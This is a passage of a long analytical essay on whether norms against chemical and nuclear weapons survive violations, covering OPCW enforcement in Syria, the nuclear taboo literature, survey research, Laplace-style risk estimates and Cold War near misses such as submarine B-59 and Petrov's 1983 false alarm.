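Chemical weapons provide much more evidence, because armies have broken the rule against them many times and the world has survived to see the results. Both sides used gas in the First World War, and in 1925 states agreed in the Geneva Protocol to ban chemical weapons in war, so states can evidently agree to ban a weapon even after it has been widely used.

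The Geneva Protocol did not forbid states from owning chemical weapons or provide for inspectors, but the main enemies in the Second World War mostly did not use gas on each other. Schelling attributed this to the threat of retaliation in kind, and thought the protocol only provided an agreement both sides could keep if they chose to. Quester notes that the United States observed the protocol without ratifying it.

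Iraq broke the rule against chemical weapons on a large scale during its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. It used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of people in a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. The United Nations Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war but imposed no sanctions for it. By Quester's reasoning, this outcome was dangerous because a government had gained from using a forbidden weapon and escaped serious punishment.

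The ban nevertheless became stronger. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, also forbids states to make or keep the weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has overseen it since 1997 and had 190 member countries by October 2013, according to UNN's *Russia failed to secure a seat on the OPCW Executive Council*. By 2023 the members that had declared stockpiles had destroyed them all, as Britain's representative, Roper, acknowledged in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*. Iraq's attacks may have helped persuade governments that the old protocol was too weak. But talks on a full ban had begun years before Halabja, and the end of the Cold War made agreement easier, so the convention doesn't show that violations strengthen norms.

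In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention later that year under Western pressure. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, but more than 100 other sites may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Chemical attacks continued after Syria joined, and the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counts at least 217 by Assad's forces since 2011 (cited in Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, 2025).

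A joint inquiry by the United Nations and the OPCW found that the Syrian government had used sarin in April 2017 and chlorine repeatedly, and that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas. Russia then vetoed the inquiry's continuation, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* recounts. The OPCW's members responded in 2018 by creating their own team to identify perpetrators. Its fifth report, in January 2026, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had released a chlorine cylinder over Kafr Zeita in October 2016. According to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, the attack injured 35 named people. The finding came more than nine years after the attack and a year after Assad fell.

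Punishment was slow and mild too. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state. They restored those rights in July 2026, after the new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors. The Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that in May the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets left over from Assad's rule. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which according to Asharq Al-Awsat was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014.

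This is a real recovery, but it happened because rebels overthrew Assad, who had stayed in power for eleven years after the Ghouta attack. The convention helped by giving the new government rules to return to and inspectors to invite.

Accusations have multiplied elsewhere. In October 2025 the OPCW's director-general told its executive council that the growing number of allegations worldwide was "of great concern" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). He also pointed out that his staff could not open an investigation on their own initiative; only member states can take decisive action.

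Several of the newer accusations concern the war in Ukraine. UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body* reports that the OPCW confirmed a toxic substance in samples from the combat zone in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukraine has called on the OPCW to identify those responsible. According to LB.ua (2026), Ukraine's own investigation concluded that Russian troops used the riot-control agent CS there in September 2024. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

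Other states have shown some disapproval. Russia fell one vote short of a seat on the OPCW's executive council in 2023, with 65 votes, then received 51 in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*. Opposition to the invasion of Ukraine probably accounts for many of the lost votes, and losing a council seat is a light penalty. The dispute has also strained the organisation. A Chinese diplomat quoted by China Daily (2025) complained that members increasingly resort to votes instead of seeking consensus.

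Many of these cases involve chemicals near the edge of the ban. Chlorine has ordinary industrial uses, and police may lawfully use CS against rioters, although the convention forbids both as weapons of war. Schelling's argument gives reason to expect trouble here, since "no chemicals" was never a possible rule and states had to draw a less obvious line. Sarin is the exception because it is unmistakably a weapon.

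In the hundred years of this record, no breach led most other states to follow. Repeated attacks by Iraq and Syria did not lead most other governments to adopt chemical weapons, and states went on destroying their stockpiles while Assad was using his. This is weaker evidence for the norm than it looks, because many armies may have had little wish to use gas. Modern troops have protective clothing, and explosives usually work better. The rule is also clearly not intact, since Syria used a banned weapon for years as a member state and remained a member.

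A norm's survival after a breach is more reassuring when a breach is unlikely to become a global catastrophe. For chemical weapons that chance is close to zero, so a rule that governments mostly obey still prevents a great deal of suffering. But a norm that survived 217 violations would not protect people from a weapon that could kill a billion of them at once, because a single violation could be the catastrophe.

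### Why some norms survive violation

Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, ask why states follow a norm. States may refrain from an act because they think it wrong or because they think restraint serves their interests, and a breach can affect these two reasons differently. Evidence that a weapon wins wars doesn't make using it right, but it can quickly change the mind of a government that held back only because it expected the weapon to be useless or too dangerous.

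Gibbons and Lieber use the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing as a test case. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all promised to spare civilians from air attack, but by 1945 air forces were burning whole cities. They conclude that the norm against nuclear use is much more fragile than most analysts understand.

Restraint on gas, unlike restraint on bombing cities, largely held in the same war. Both sides in Europe could have retaliated in kind with either weapon, so fear of retaliation can't fully explain the difference. Schelling's argument explains part of it. Air forces could attack a port, then a factory beside some houses, then the houses where the factory's workers lived, without any step being obviously different from the last. Usefulness probably mattered as well, since commanders believed that bombing cities could win the war and few believed it of gas. Nuclear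 weapons, like gas, have a clear line between use and non-use. Whether commanders also came to see them as useful, as they did bombing, would depend on how well the first use worked.

After a violation, states may disagree over whether the norm applies to that case or over whether the norm is right at all. The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that disputes about a norm's application can strengthen it, while widespread disputes about its rightness are likely to weaken it.

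By this measure, the ban on chemical weapons is stronger than the number of attacks suggests. When OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqib, Assad's government said it "categorically denies" using poison gas there or in any other Syrian town, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Russia's representative called the accusations against his country "absolutely groundless" in TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Neither government claimed a right to use chemical weapons. A false denial doesn't help the victims and can delay punishment for years, but it keeps the rule in place for everyone else.

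A government that used a nuclear weapon would find it much harder to deny doing so. It could not pass off the destruction of a city as an industrial leak, and in a war between two states there would seldom be much doubt about who was responsible. It would probably have to defend its action instead. It might say that its survival was at stake and that no other country should treat the attack as a precedent, which would leave most of the norm in place. Or it might say that nuclear weapons are like any other weapons, and the remaining nuclear-armed states would then have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether they agreed.

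## What has kept nuclear weapons unused since 1945

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki, although many people expected that one soon would. In 1960, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald quotes him at the start of her book *The Nuclear Taboo*, where she observes that armies that found a weapon useful in one war rarely leave it unused in the next.

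The usual explanation is that governments fear retaliation. Other scholars think leaders have come to see nuclear weapons as wrong, want to protect their countries' reputations, or worry about the example they would set. Any of these motives could lower p, the yearly chance that a state uses a nuclear weapon, but each would fail in different circumstances.

### Enemies who could not retaliate

Tannenwald (1999), an earlier article also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, accepts that fear of retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons on each other after the late 1950s, when American cities began to be vulnerable. The evidence for this is less clear than it seems, because the two countries never fought a conventional war with each other either. If they had fought one without using nuclear weapons, it would be easier to credit fear of retaliation. The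 political scientist John Mueller argues that industrial countries were losing interest in major war anyway, which would make nuclear weapons irrelevant to the peace.

Fear of retaliation explains much less when the enemy has no nuclear weapons. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, counted ten significant wars between a nuclear-armed state and an opponent without nuclear weapons, and nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of them. (If states used them in half of such wars, ten in a row without nuclear use would be about a one-in-a-thousand event, but if they used them in one war in ten, it would happen about a third of the time.)

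In five of the ten wars, the side without nuclear weapons attacked. China sent troops against American forces in Korea in 1950, and North Vietnam launched offensives against them in the 1960s and 1970s. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Iraq attacked Israel in 1991. Paul argues that these leaders relied partly on a norm against nuclear use. He says they were also confident because their aims were often limited, nuclear weapons could not help many of the defenders achieve their goals, and allies or a superpower might have restrained the defender.

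Practical reasons may be enough to explain why Britain didn't use nuclear weapons in the Falklands War. Deterrence doesn't explain it, because Argentina could not have retaliated in kind. But Britain wanted to recover islands where its own people lived, and it did so within three months using conventional forces. Since it could win without nuclear weapons, the war doesn't show what a country would do to avoid losing. The Soviet Union did fail in Afghanistan without using them, but guerrillas scattered across mountains are poor targets. Korea and Vietnam are better tests, because the United States was suffering heavy losses in both wars and some of its commanders wanted to use the bomb.

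### How the bomb became a special weapon

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as the belief that first use of nuclear weapons is wrong. She separates this belief from the record of non-use because the record cannot be its own explanation. She looks for evidence of the belief in what leaders told one another, in treaties and in military policy. She argues that no explanation of non-use is complete without the taboo, but does not claim that it explains most of the record.

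Leaders who believe that a civilized country does not use nuclear weapons may never seriously consider using them, and even a leader who doesn't believe this may hold back because other people believe it.

Few people felt this way in 1945. Surveys after the war found that at least 80 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces how attitudes changed. The day after the Nagasaki bombing, President Harry Truman ordered a halt, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later put the bombs under civilian rather than military control. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones as "weapons of mass destruction", separate from conventional arms. Two years later, 500 million people signed a petition to ban the bomb.

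A communist-led organization started the petition, and the Soviet Union had an interest in discrediting a weapon in which the United States was far ahead, so self-interest helped create the norm against using nuclear weapons. But the movement against nuclear weapons and the states that didn't have them also pushed for the norm, despite resistance from successive American governments. This counts against the view that international norms reflect only what the strongest states want.

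"Taboo" is a strong word for the result, because people don't usually plan to break a taboo, but nuclear-armed states have detailed plans for nuclear war. The law is also unsettled. In 1996 the World Court called nuclear use "generally" unlawful but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. Tannenwald herself says the prohibition is not yet fully robust.

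### Korea

In late 1950 Chinese troops entered the Korean War and threatened American and allied forces with defeat. The Soviet Union had tested its first nuclear weapon the year before but had little ability to strike the United States. Truman and his advisers considered using atomic bombs at several points during the first year of the war but decided against it.

Some of their reasons were military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, wanted to keep a small stockpile for a possible war in Europe and saw few useful targets in Korea. They also feared that the bomb would frighten enemies less if it failed to win a battle. Other reasons were political. A State Department official warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering using the bomb, the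 British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington.

It is hard to separate the military reasons for not using nuclear weapons in Korea from the political and moral ones. Officers tended to find good targets there if they favoured using the weapons and none if they opposed it. Few argued that good targets existed but that the United States should not use nuclear weapons on them. The claim that there were no suitable targets may therefore have partly reflected moral objections. American forces were also badly prepared to use atomic weapons on a battlefield, and Tannenwald suggests that Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon had slowed the preparations.

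Truman's restraint also had limits. In April 1951 Matthew Ridgway, the American commander in Korea, received authority to launch an atomic strike if China made a major air attack from outside Korea.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, saw atomic weapons as a cheaper way to end the Korean War. He told his National Security Council that the "tabu" surrounding them would have to be destroyed. He said this in private to advisers more sceptical than he was, so it was not a bluff aimed at China. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed with him but admitted that world opinion ruled out using the bomb at the time.

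In May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China if the peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, then hit them with atomic weapons. A few weeks later China agreed to acceptable terms, and the two sides signed a truce.

Tannenwald claims only that in 1953 the taboo discouraged casual use of the bomb and allowed time for other developments. Eisenhower wanted to break the taboo, and his complaints about it suggest that it was a real obstacle. Still, he might have used the bomb if China had held out for better terms, so American restraint that spring depended partly on China's decision not to.

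### Vietnam and Iraq

The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using any of its thousands of nuclear weapons, although it had suitable targets, including ports, bridges and railways. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played very little part in the decision. China's conventional forces were a deterrent, though, because officials worried that a nuclear attack on North Vietnam might bring the Chinese army into the war, as had happened in Korea.

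Several leading officials also thought using nuclear weapons was wrong. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use them first. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, favoured aggressive military action in Vietnam but objected to nuclear weapons because of the fallout, the political damage and the number of civilians they would kill.

The clearest evidence of a line people would not cross comes from Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation. In 1965 he described hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion over the battlefield would drive ordinary projectiles at the enemy, so that the target suffered only conventional damage. Everybody in the room opposed it, even in a version where the nuclear explosion would occur in the United States. They can't have been objecting to the damage at the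 target. Either they felt that any nuclear explosion in war was wrong, or they wanted to protect the simple rule of "no use" that Schelling thought so valuable.

In 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington shut the group down because they feared a leak, but rumours spread anyway and caused a public outcry.

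Richard Nixon seems to have had no moral objection to nuclear weapons. In 1969 his advisers drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on its supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Tannenwald concludes that he did not share the taboo but could not ignore the many people who did. The evidence is imperfect because it comes partly from memoirs. Nixon later said that he had considered using nuclear weapons to end the war, while Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, denied that the government had considered them in any actual crisis. McNamara's memory may also have been selective. In 1997 he insisted that world opinion played no part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons, which Tannenwald finds implausible.

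By the 1991 Gulf War, American officials were defending the taboo themselves. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the United States could have used its own against Iraqi troops in the desert without killing many civilians. When the defense secretary asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons, although his government hinted in public that it might.

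As a test of the taboo, the Gulf War has the same weakness as the Falklands War, since the United States could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that this does not explain why everyone assumed that conventional weapons should come first. She also suggests that the taboo makes people less likely to question destruction by other means. The bombing of Iraq destroyed much of the country's electricity and water supply, which indirectly led to large numbers of civilian deaths.

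### Reputation and precedent

T. V. Paul later developed an explanation he calls a tradition of non-use. As The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarizes it, the consequences of a nuclear attack are so horrendous that the attacker's reputation would suffer badly, so governments deter themselves. This describes Eisenhower and Nixon better than "taboo" does, because they were weighing the consequences and might have accepted them in other circumstances.

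But using a nuclear weapon damages a state's reputation only if others think doing so is wrong or reckless. Paul's explanation therefore depends on something like Tannenwald's norm, even if the leader making the decision doesn't believe in it. The two scholars disagree more about how many leaders have accepted the norm themselves than about what happened.

Scott Sagan of Stanford University contributed *The Contingent Taboo* to a symposium on Tannenwald's book. According to E-International Relations, he holds that non-use has become a tradition of prudence, based on the weapons' destructiveness and concern about setting a precedent. A leader who reasons this way holds back so that others will do the same in future. The restraint is contingent because it would lose its purpose if others were going to use nuclear weapons anyway.

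Tannenwald objects that a single violation could easily disrupt a tradition of this kind. That is a reason to worry about the tradition, but Sagan could still be right about why leaders have held back. Tannenwald's evidence from the 1950s is a better objection. She found little sign that officials in the Korean War worried about setting a precedent by showing the world that nuclear weapons were usable. Such worries became prominent only in the 1960s, when more countries seemed likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Concern about precedent may therefore have helped to maintain restraint without having started it.

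### More armed states, or a tempting target

None of these explanations gives exact predictions, but they have different implications for two situations that could arise.

| Main reason for restraint | If more states acquire nuclear weapons | If a leader sees an advantage in using one |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | More states can retaliate, but restraint has to hold between more pairs of rivals | The leader holds back only if somebody can hit back |
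| Taboo | Much depends on whether the new states accept the norm | A leader who accepts it holds back anyway, and one who doesn't may fear those who do |
| Reputation | States that are already isolated have less to lose | The leader may go ahead if enough is at stake |
| Prudence about precedent | A first use could have more imitators, so there is more reason to avoid it | The leader holds back while others' future restraint seems worth more than the advantage |

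Kenneth Waltz, a leading deterrence theorist, thought that nuclear weapons make war less likely and that their spread might do more good than harm. One problem with this view is that pairs of nuclear states multiply faster than the states themselves. Nine states form 36 pairs, and twelve would form 66. Most pairs would not be enemies, but each new hostile pair would need forces that could survive a surprise attack and leaders who trusted that they could. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, notes that some observers already think the old stability has gone. States without nuclear weapons also can't threaten nuclear retaliation themselves, so they need an armed ally's protection. War on the Rocks questions how far Washington would go to defend an ally at the risk of nuclear war.

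So far nuclear weapons have spread slowly. In the 1990s, the negotiators of a treaty to ban nuclear tests judged that 44 countries had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, yet only nine have them. Tannenwald thinks this is hard to explain by deterrence alone, since Sweden and Switzerland could have built them and had no American security guarantee.

Several reasons for restraint can operate at once, so a leader who does not fear retaliation may still care about reputation. The greatest danger therefore comes from a government that faces an enemy that cannot retaliate, has few allies to lose, sees nuclear weapons as no different from other weapons, and expects to be defeated without them. These four conditions have rarely occurred together since 1945, so the record gives little evidence of what such a government would do.

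### What people say they would accept

If leaders hold back partly because they fear an outcry, it matters how strongly the public would object. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans about nuclear and conventional strikes on a hypothetical al-Qaeda weapons laboratory and varied how likely each was to succeed. Respondents showed only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and their answers depended largely on which weapon was more likely to succeed.

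In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tried to recreate Truman's 1945 choice by surveying a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 (Stanford News, 2017). Respondents read an invented news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could either send troops to march on Tehran, which would lead to many American deaths, or attack an Iranian city from the air to try to end the war.

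The invasion would have killed 20,000 American soldiers. Each respondent read about one of three air attacks: a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, a nuclear attack that would kill the same number, or a nuclear attack that would kill two million. According to War on the Rocks, respondents preferred either of the attacks that would kill 100,000 to the invasion. The attack that would kill two million was less popular than the invasion, but Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half of respondents preferred it and 59 per cent said they would approve if the president had ordered it.

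Saving American lives was not the only motive. Another version of the story offered a settlement that would end the war but keep Ayatollah Khamenei as Iran's spiritual leader. More than 40 per cent of respondents still preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*.

Sagan and Valentino concluded that most Americans had accepted neither the nuclear taboo nor a strong norm against killing civilians, and that public opinion was unlikely to restrain a president in wartime. The first conclusion seems right for the situation they described, since it is hard to claim that people find an act unthinkable when 59 per cent would approve of it.

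The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. Eisenhower and Nixon worried about allied governments and organized protest as well as majority opinion at home, and a minority can stage large protests. The survey also gave people an unusually clear choice. A real president would have to weigh what other countries might do next and whether the bombs would decide the war, which the Joint Chiefs doubted in Korea. Still, a president who read these results might expect less trouble at home than Nixon did.

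*Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of research on non-use, describes how some researchers have used war games to study how officials behave. Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of 26 games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not the enemy had them. This suggests that leaders may be more cautious than the public. However, the games put nobody's career or country at risk, and the players belonged to a generation that remembered Hiroshima. Surveys and games with Americans also cannot show how the leaders of Russia, Pakistan or North Korea would behave.

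Research on public attitudes distinguishes two moral objections to using nuclear weapons. Some people think it is wrong in itself, while others object because the weapons kill civilians. The second objection is weaker against a small weapon used on a warship or on troops in a desert, which is the kind of use a leader might find easiest to justify.

### Threats, plans and wars since 2022

According to E-International Relations, Russia has used open and implied nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine to keep NATO out and hold on to captured territory. President Vladimir Putin has also lowered the threshold for nuclear use in Russia's official doctrine. The Economist's *Russia's invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo* treats the norm against nuclear use as already damaged.

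Yet Russia has not used a nuclear weapon, even after Ukraine, which has none, sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. This is another case of a non-nuclear state attacking a nuclear-armed one, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. A nuclear attack might have brought NATO into the war. China, whose president, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats in November 2022, might have withdrawn its support for Russia. It is also unclear how much a nuclear weapon would have helped on the battlefield.

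A threat is weak evidence that a government intends to act. In 1991 the United States made vague nuclear threats against Iraq, although President George H. W. Bush had already decided not to use nuclear weapons. But threats can still weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons, because people may come to see nuclear attacks as acceptable if leaders talk about them as an ordinary option.

In 2017 President Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". Tannenwald (2018), in *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?*, wrote that the norm was still widely shared but under pressure from his administration and from other nuclear-armed governments. On 7 April 2026 Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization" if it did not meet his demands. The physicist Frank von Hippel and the former Iranian diplomat Seyed Hossein Mousavian, in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation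 regime* (2026), interpret this as a barely veiled threat of nuclear attack. They add that any country in Iran's position would want nuclear weapons.

The United States bombed Iran in two campaigns, in June 2025 and from the end of February 2026, both times alongside Israel. Iran could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and some of its nuclear facilities were deep underground, where a nuclear weapon might have been more effective. The United States attacked them with very large conventional bombs instead. Fear of nuclear retaliation from Iran cannot explain that choice. A taboo against using nuclear weapons could, but so could a belief that conventional bombs were good enough.

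Official policy has been moving towards a larger role for nuclear weapons. In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing after a pause of more than three decades, presenting this as a response to possible Russian and Chinese tests. A test would end another long period of restraint, though it would not be an attack. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped how many weapons the two countries could deploy but had not banned their use.

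The Pentagon was drafting a new nuclear strategy in September 2026. Elbridge Colby, the official in charge, said he was looking at "expanding options" for the president, which observers took to mean more low-yield weapons for regional use. According to Firstpost's *'Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces'* (2026), supporters of these weapons argue that an enemy would hold back if it knew it would lose at every level of escalation. The nuclear policy analyst Joe Cirincione answers that such weapons make nuclear war more likely, and that almost every war game in which players used them ended in global war.

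During the Korean War, Eisenhower became more willing to consider nuclear weapons once small ones were available, which supports Cirincione. But the planners who heard Cohen's proposals for Vietnam in 1965 rejected even weapons that would have done only conventional damage. Smaller weapons may not tempt leaders who distinguish nuclear from conventional war, but a leader who doesn't make that distinction can more easily find a use for them.

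In Japan, the debate is about owning nuclear weapons. Since 1967 the country's policy has been not to possess them, produce them or allow them on its territory. *Japan says it's time for 'taboo-free' discussions about acquiring nuclear weapons* (Muzaffar, 2026) reports that the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called for a discussion "without taboos" in September 2026. He pointed to the arsenals of China, Russia and North Korea, but said the government was not committing to any policy. The mayor of Nagasaki, Suzuki Shiro, has called nuclear weapons an "absolute evil" and wants the government to keep the 1967 policy. Japan could acquire nuclear weapons without breaking the norm against using them first, but a tenth government would then have to hold back, and Japan's neighbours might decide that they need nuclear weapons too.

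## What eighty-one years without nuclear use can prove

If there had been a 10 per cent chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in every year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without another nuclear attack would have been about one in 5,000. The annual risk has therefore almost certainly been lower than 10 per cent, whatever the reason. The record is much less informative about smaller risks.

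| Yearly chance of a nuclear attack somewhere | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of another century without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.02 per cent | almost zero |
| 3.6 per cent | 5 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 44 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 99 per cent | 99 per cent |

If the hazard h is the same every year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is (1 − h)^81, which falls to 5 per cent when h is about 3.6 per cent. The record therefore excludes higher constant hazards at 95 per cent confidence, meaning that they would produce such a long period without nuclear use less than one time in twenty. A hazard of 1 per cent is well below this limit, yet it would make a nuclear attack in the next century more likely than not. Excluding a hazard of 0.1 per cent at the same confidence would take nearly 3,000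 years without nuclear use.

Eighty-one years without nuclear use are only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent. Somebody who found those two figures equally plausible in 1945 should now think the lower one about twice as likely, but the record does not prove that the risk is that low.

### Laplace's rule

To turn the record into a forecast, one also has to decide how plausible each hazard was before the count began. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value between zero and one as equally likely. After n years without an event, his rule puts the chance of one in the next year at

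1/(n + 2)

With n = 81, that is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. The chance of m further years without an event is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

which comes to 82/182, or about 45 per cent, for another century. (Treating 1.2 per cent as a fixed hazard would give only 30 per cent, which is the mistake that *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* criticized.)

Laplace's starting point is hard to defend here because it assumes, before any evidence, an even chance that the annual hazard exceeded 50 per cent. One alternative is Bostrom's log-uniform prior, which makes each order of magnitude about equally likely. The results then depend on the smallest hazard one is willing to consider.

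| Belief about the hazard before 1945 | Chance of nuclear use next year | Chance of another century without use |
|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely | 1.2 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Log-uniform, from 1 in 10,000 to certainty | 0.3 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Log-uniform, from 1 in a million to certainty | 0.14 per cent | 91 per cent |

People who agree about everything that has happened since 1945 can therefore disagree by a factor of eight or nine about the chance of nuclear use next year. More years without nuclear use would bring their estimates closer, but very slowly.

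Starting the count just after Nagasaki also makes the record look better. If 1945 counts as one year with nuclear use out of 82, Laplace's method gives a 2.4 per cent chance of nuclear use next year and only a 20 per cent chance of a century without it. There is a fair case for leaving out 1945, since only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. But the same argument could justify leaving out other years that differed from the present.

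### Eighty-one different years

All these calculations assume a constant hazard, although only one state had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them now. Counting each state from its first test, and Israel from about 1967, the nine have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 520 years without using them since Nagasaki. If every state is equally dangerous in every year, this record rules out a yearly chance of use above about 0.6 per cent for each state. With nine states acting independently, the total hazard today could be up to 5 per cent a year, compared with 3.6 per cent from the simple count. If the danger comes from pairs of armed states, which have increased faster than the number of states, the limit is above 6 per cent.

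Eighty-one years without nuclear use is also weaker evidence than it seems if most of the danger comes in a few crises. Suppose there have been ten crises in which a government might really have used a nuclear weapon. Getting through all ten without nuclear use rules out only a chance of use above 26 per cent per crisis, and the quiet years in between add almost no evidence.

Some changes have made nuclear war less likely, or at least less destructive. Arsenals are far smaller than in 1986, and leaders can telephone each other. But the former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller told the Carnegie Corporation that Russia and the United States now have no major limits on each other's nuclear arsenals, for the first time in about 50 years. The absence of nuclear use while treaties limited those arsenals may be poor evidence of what will happen without such limits.

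The number of attacks is also the same, zero, for a year in which nobody thought of using a nuclear weapon and a year in which somebody nearly did. The history of near misses might help tell those years apart.

### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left their base near Murmansk for Cuba. The US Navy did not know that each carried one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

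Later that month, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships began hunting for submarines around Cuba. The Navy announced that it would drop four or five harmless explosive charges to signal a submerged submarine to surface. The State Department passed the message on to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the Soviet commanders later said they never received it. Peace News, a British pacifist magazine, says the message did reach B-59.

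On 27 October American ships surrounded B-59, whose batteries were almost flat. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on board, described the scene in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments, and men were fainting in the foul air. The crew could not tell whether the explosions around them were signals or an attack. After one especially strong blast, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that war might already have started. Then he controlled his anger, consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and one other officer, and decided to surface.

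Other accounts describe a second dangerous moment, after B-59 surfaced. An American aircraft flew low over the submarine, shone a searchlight on it and fired past it. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer carrying his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. In the historian Serhii Plokhy's version, as Peace News reports it, a nearby American destroyer was flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour.

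The National Security Archive (2022) points out that none of the four men whose accounts support this second story saw what happened on the tower. Savitsky died before the incident became public. Arkhipov's only known public statement, from 1997, describes the aircraft but does not mention his own part. He said the captain could have dived by instinct and then taken the situation for war, but that within a couple of minutes it became clear nobody was attacking them.

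It is also unclear who could have stopped Savitsky. According to Peace News, he needed the consent of both Arkhipov and the political officer. But according to the Archive, a commander was certainly authorized to use his weapons in war, and Savitsky apparently thought that war had begun. If he didn't need consent, the only obstacles to his setting off a nuclear explosion in anger were Arkhipov's persuasion and a man stuck on the stairs.

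*New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concluded that poor communications and faulty equipment might have led the Soviet commanders to consider nuclear weapons more than once during the crisis. Peace News claims that firing the torpedo would have started a global nuclear war. That is possible, but nobody knows how President Kennedy would have responded to losing warships.

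### The autumn of 1983

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the officer on night duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker from which the Soviet military monitored its early-warning satellites. The satellite system showed an American missile on its way and then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). It had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. Petrov had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and radar had not confirmed these. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he could not be certain.

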